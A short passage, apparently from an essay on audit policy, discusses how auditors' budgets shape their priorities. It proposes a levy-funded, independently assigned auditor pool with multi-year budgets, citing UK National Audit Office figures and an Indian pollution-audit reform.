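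Auditors also have to justify their own budgets. The National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts the financial benefit of its work in 2025 at £2.6 billion, including lower costs, better services and other benefits to citizens. If Parliament judged the office mainly by that total, the office would have a reason to examine overpriced contracts before the quality of care homes, because savings on contracts are easier to count.

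For private systems, a levy on the companies under audit could pay for a central pool like Gujarat's. The levy should not depend on the findings, and an independent body should assign the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. An audit of a social media feed or a national insurance programme would cost far more, and its benefits would be harder to price. The body that runs the pool would also need a budget fixed for several years, so that a critical report could not lead to a budget cut the following year.
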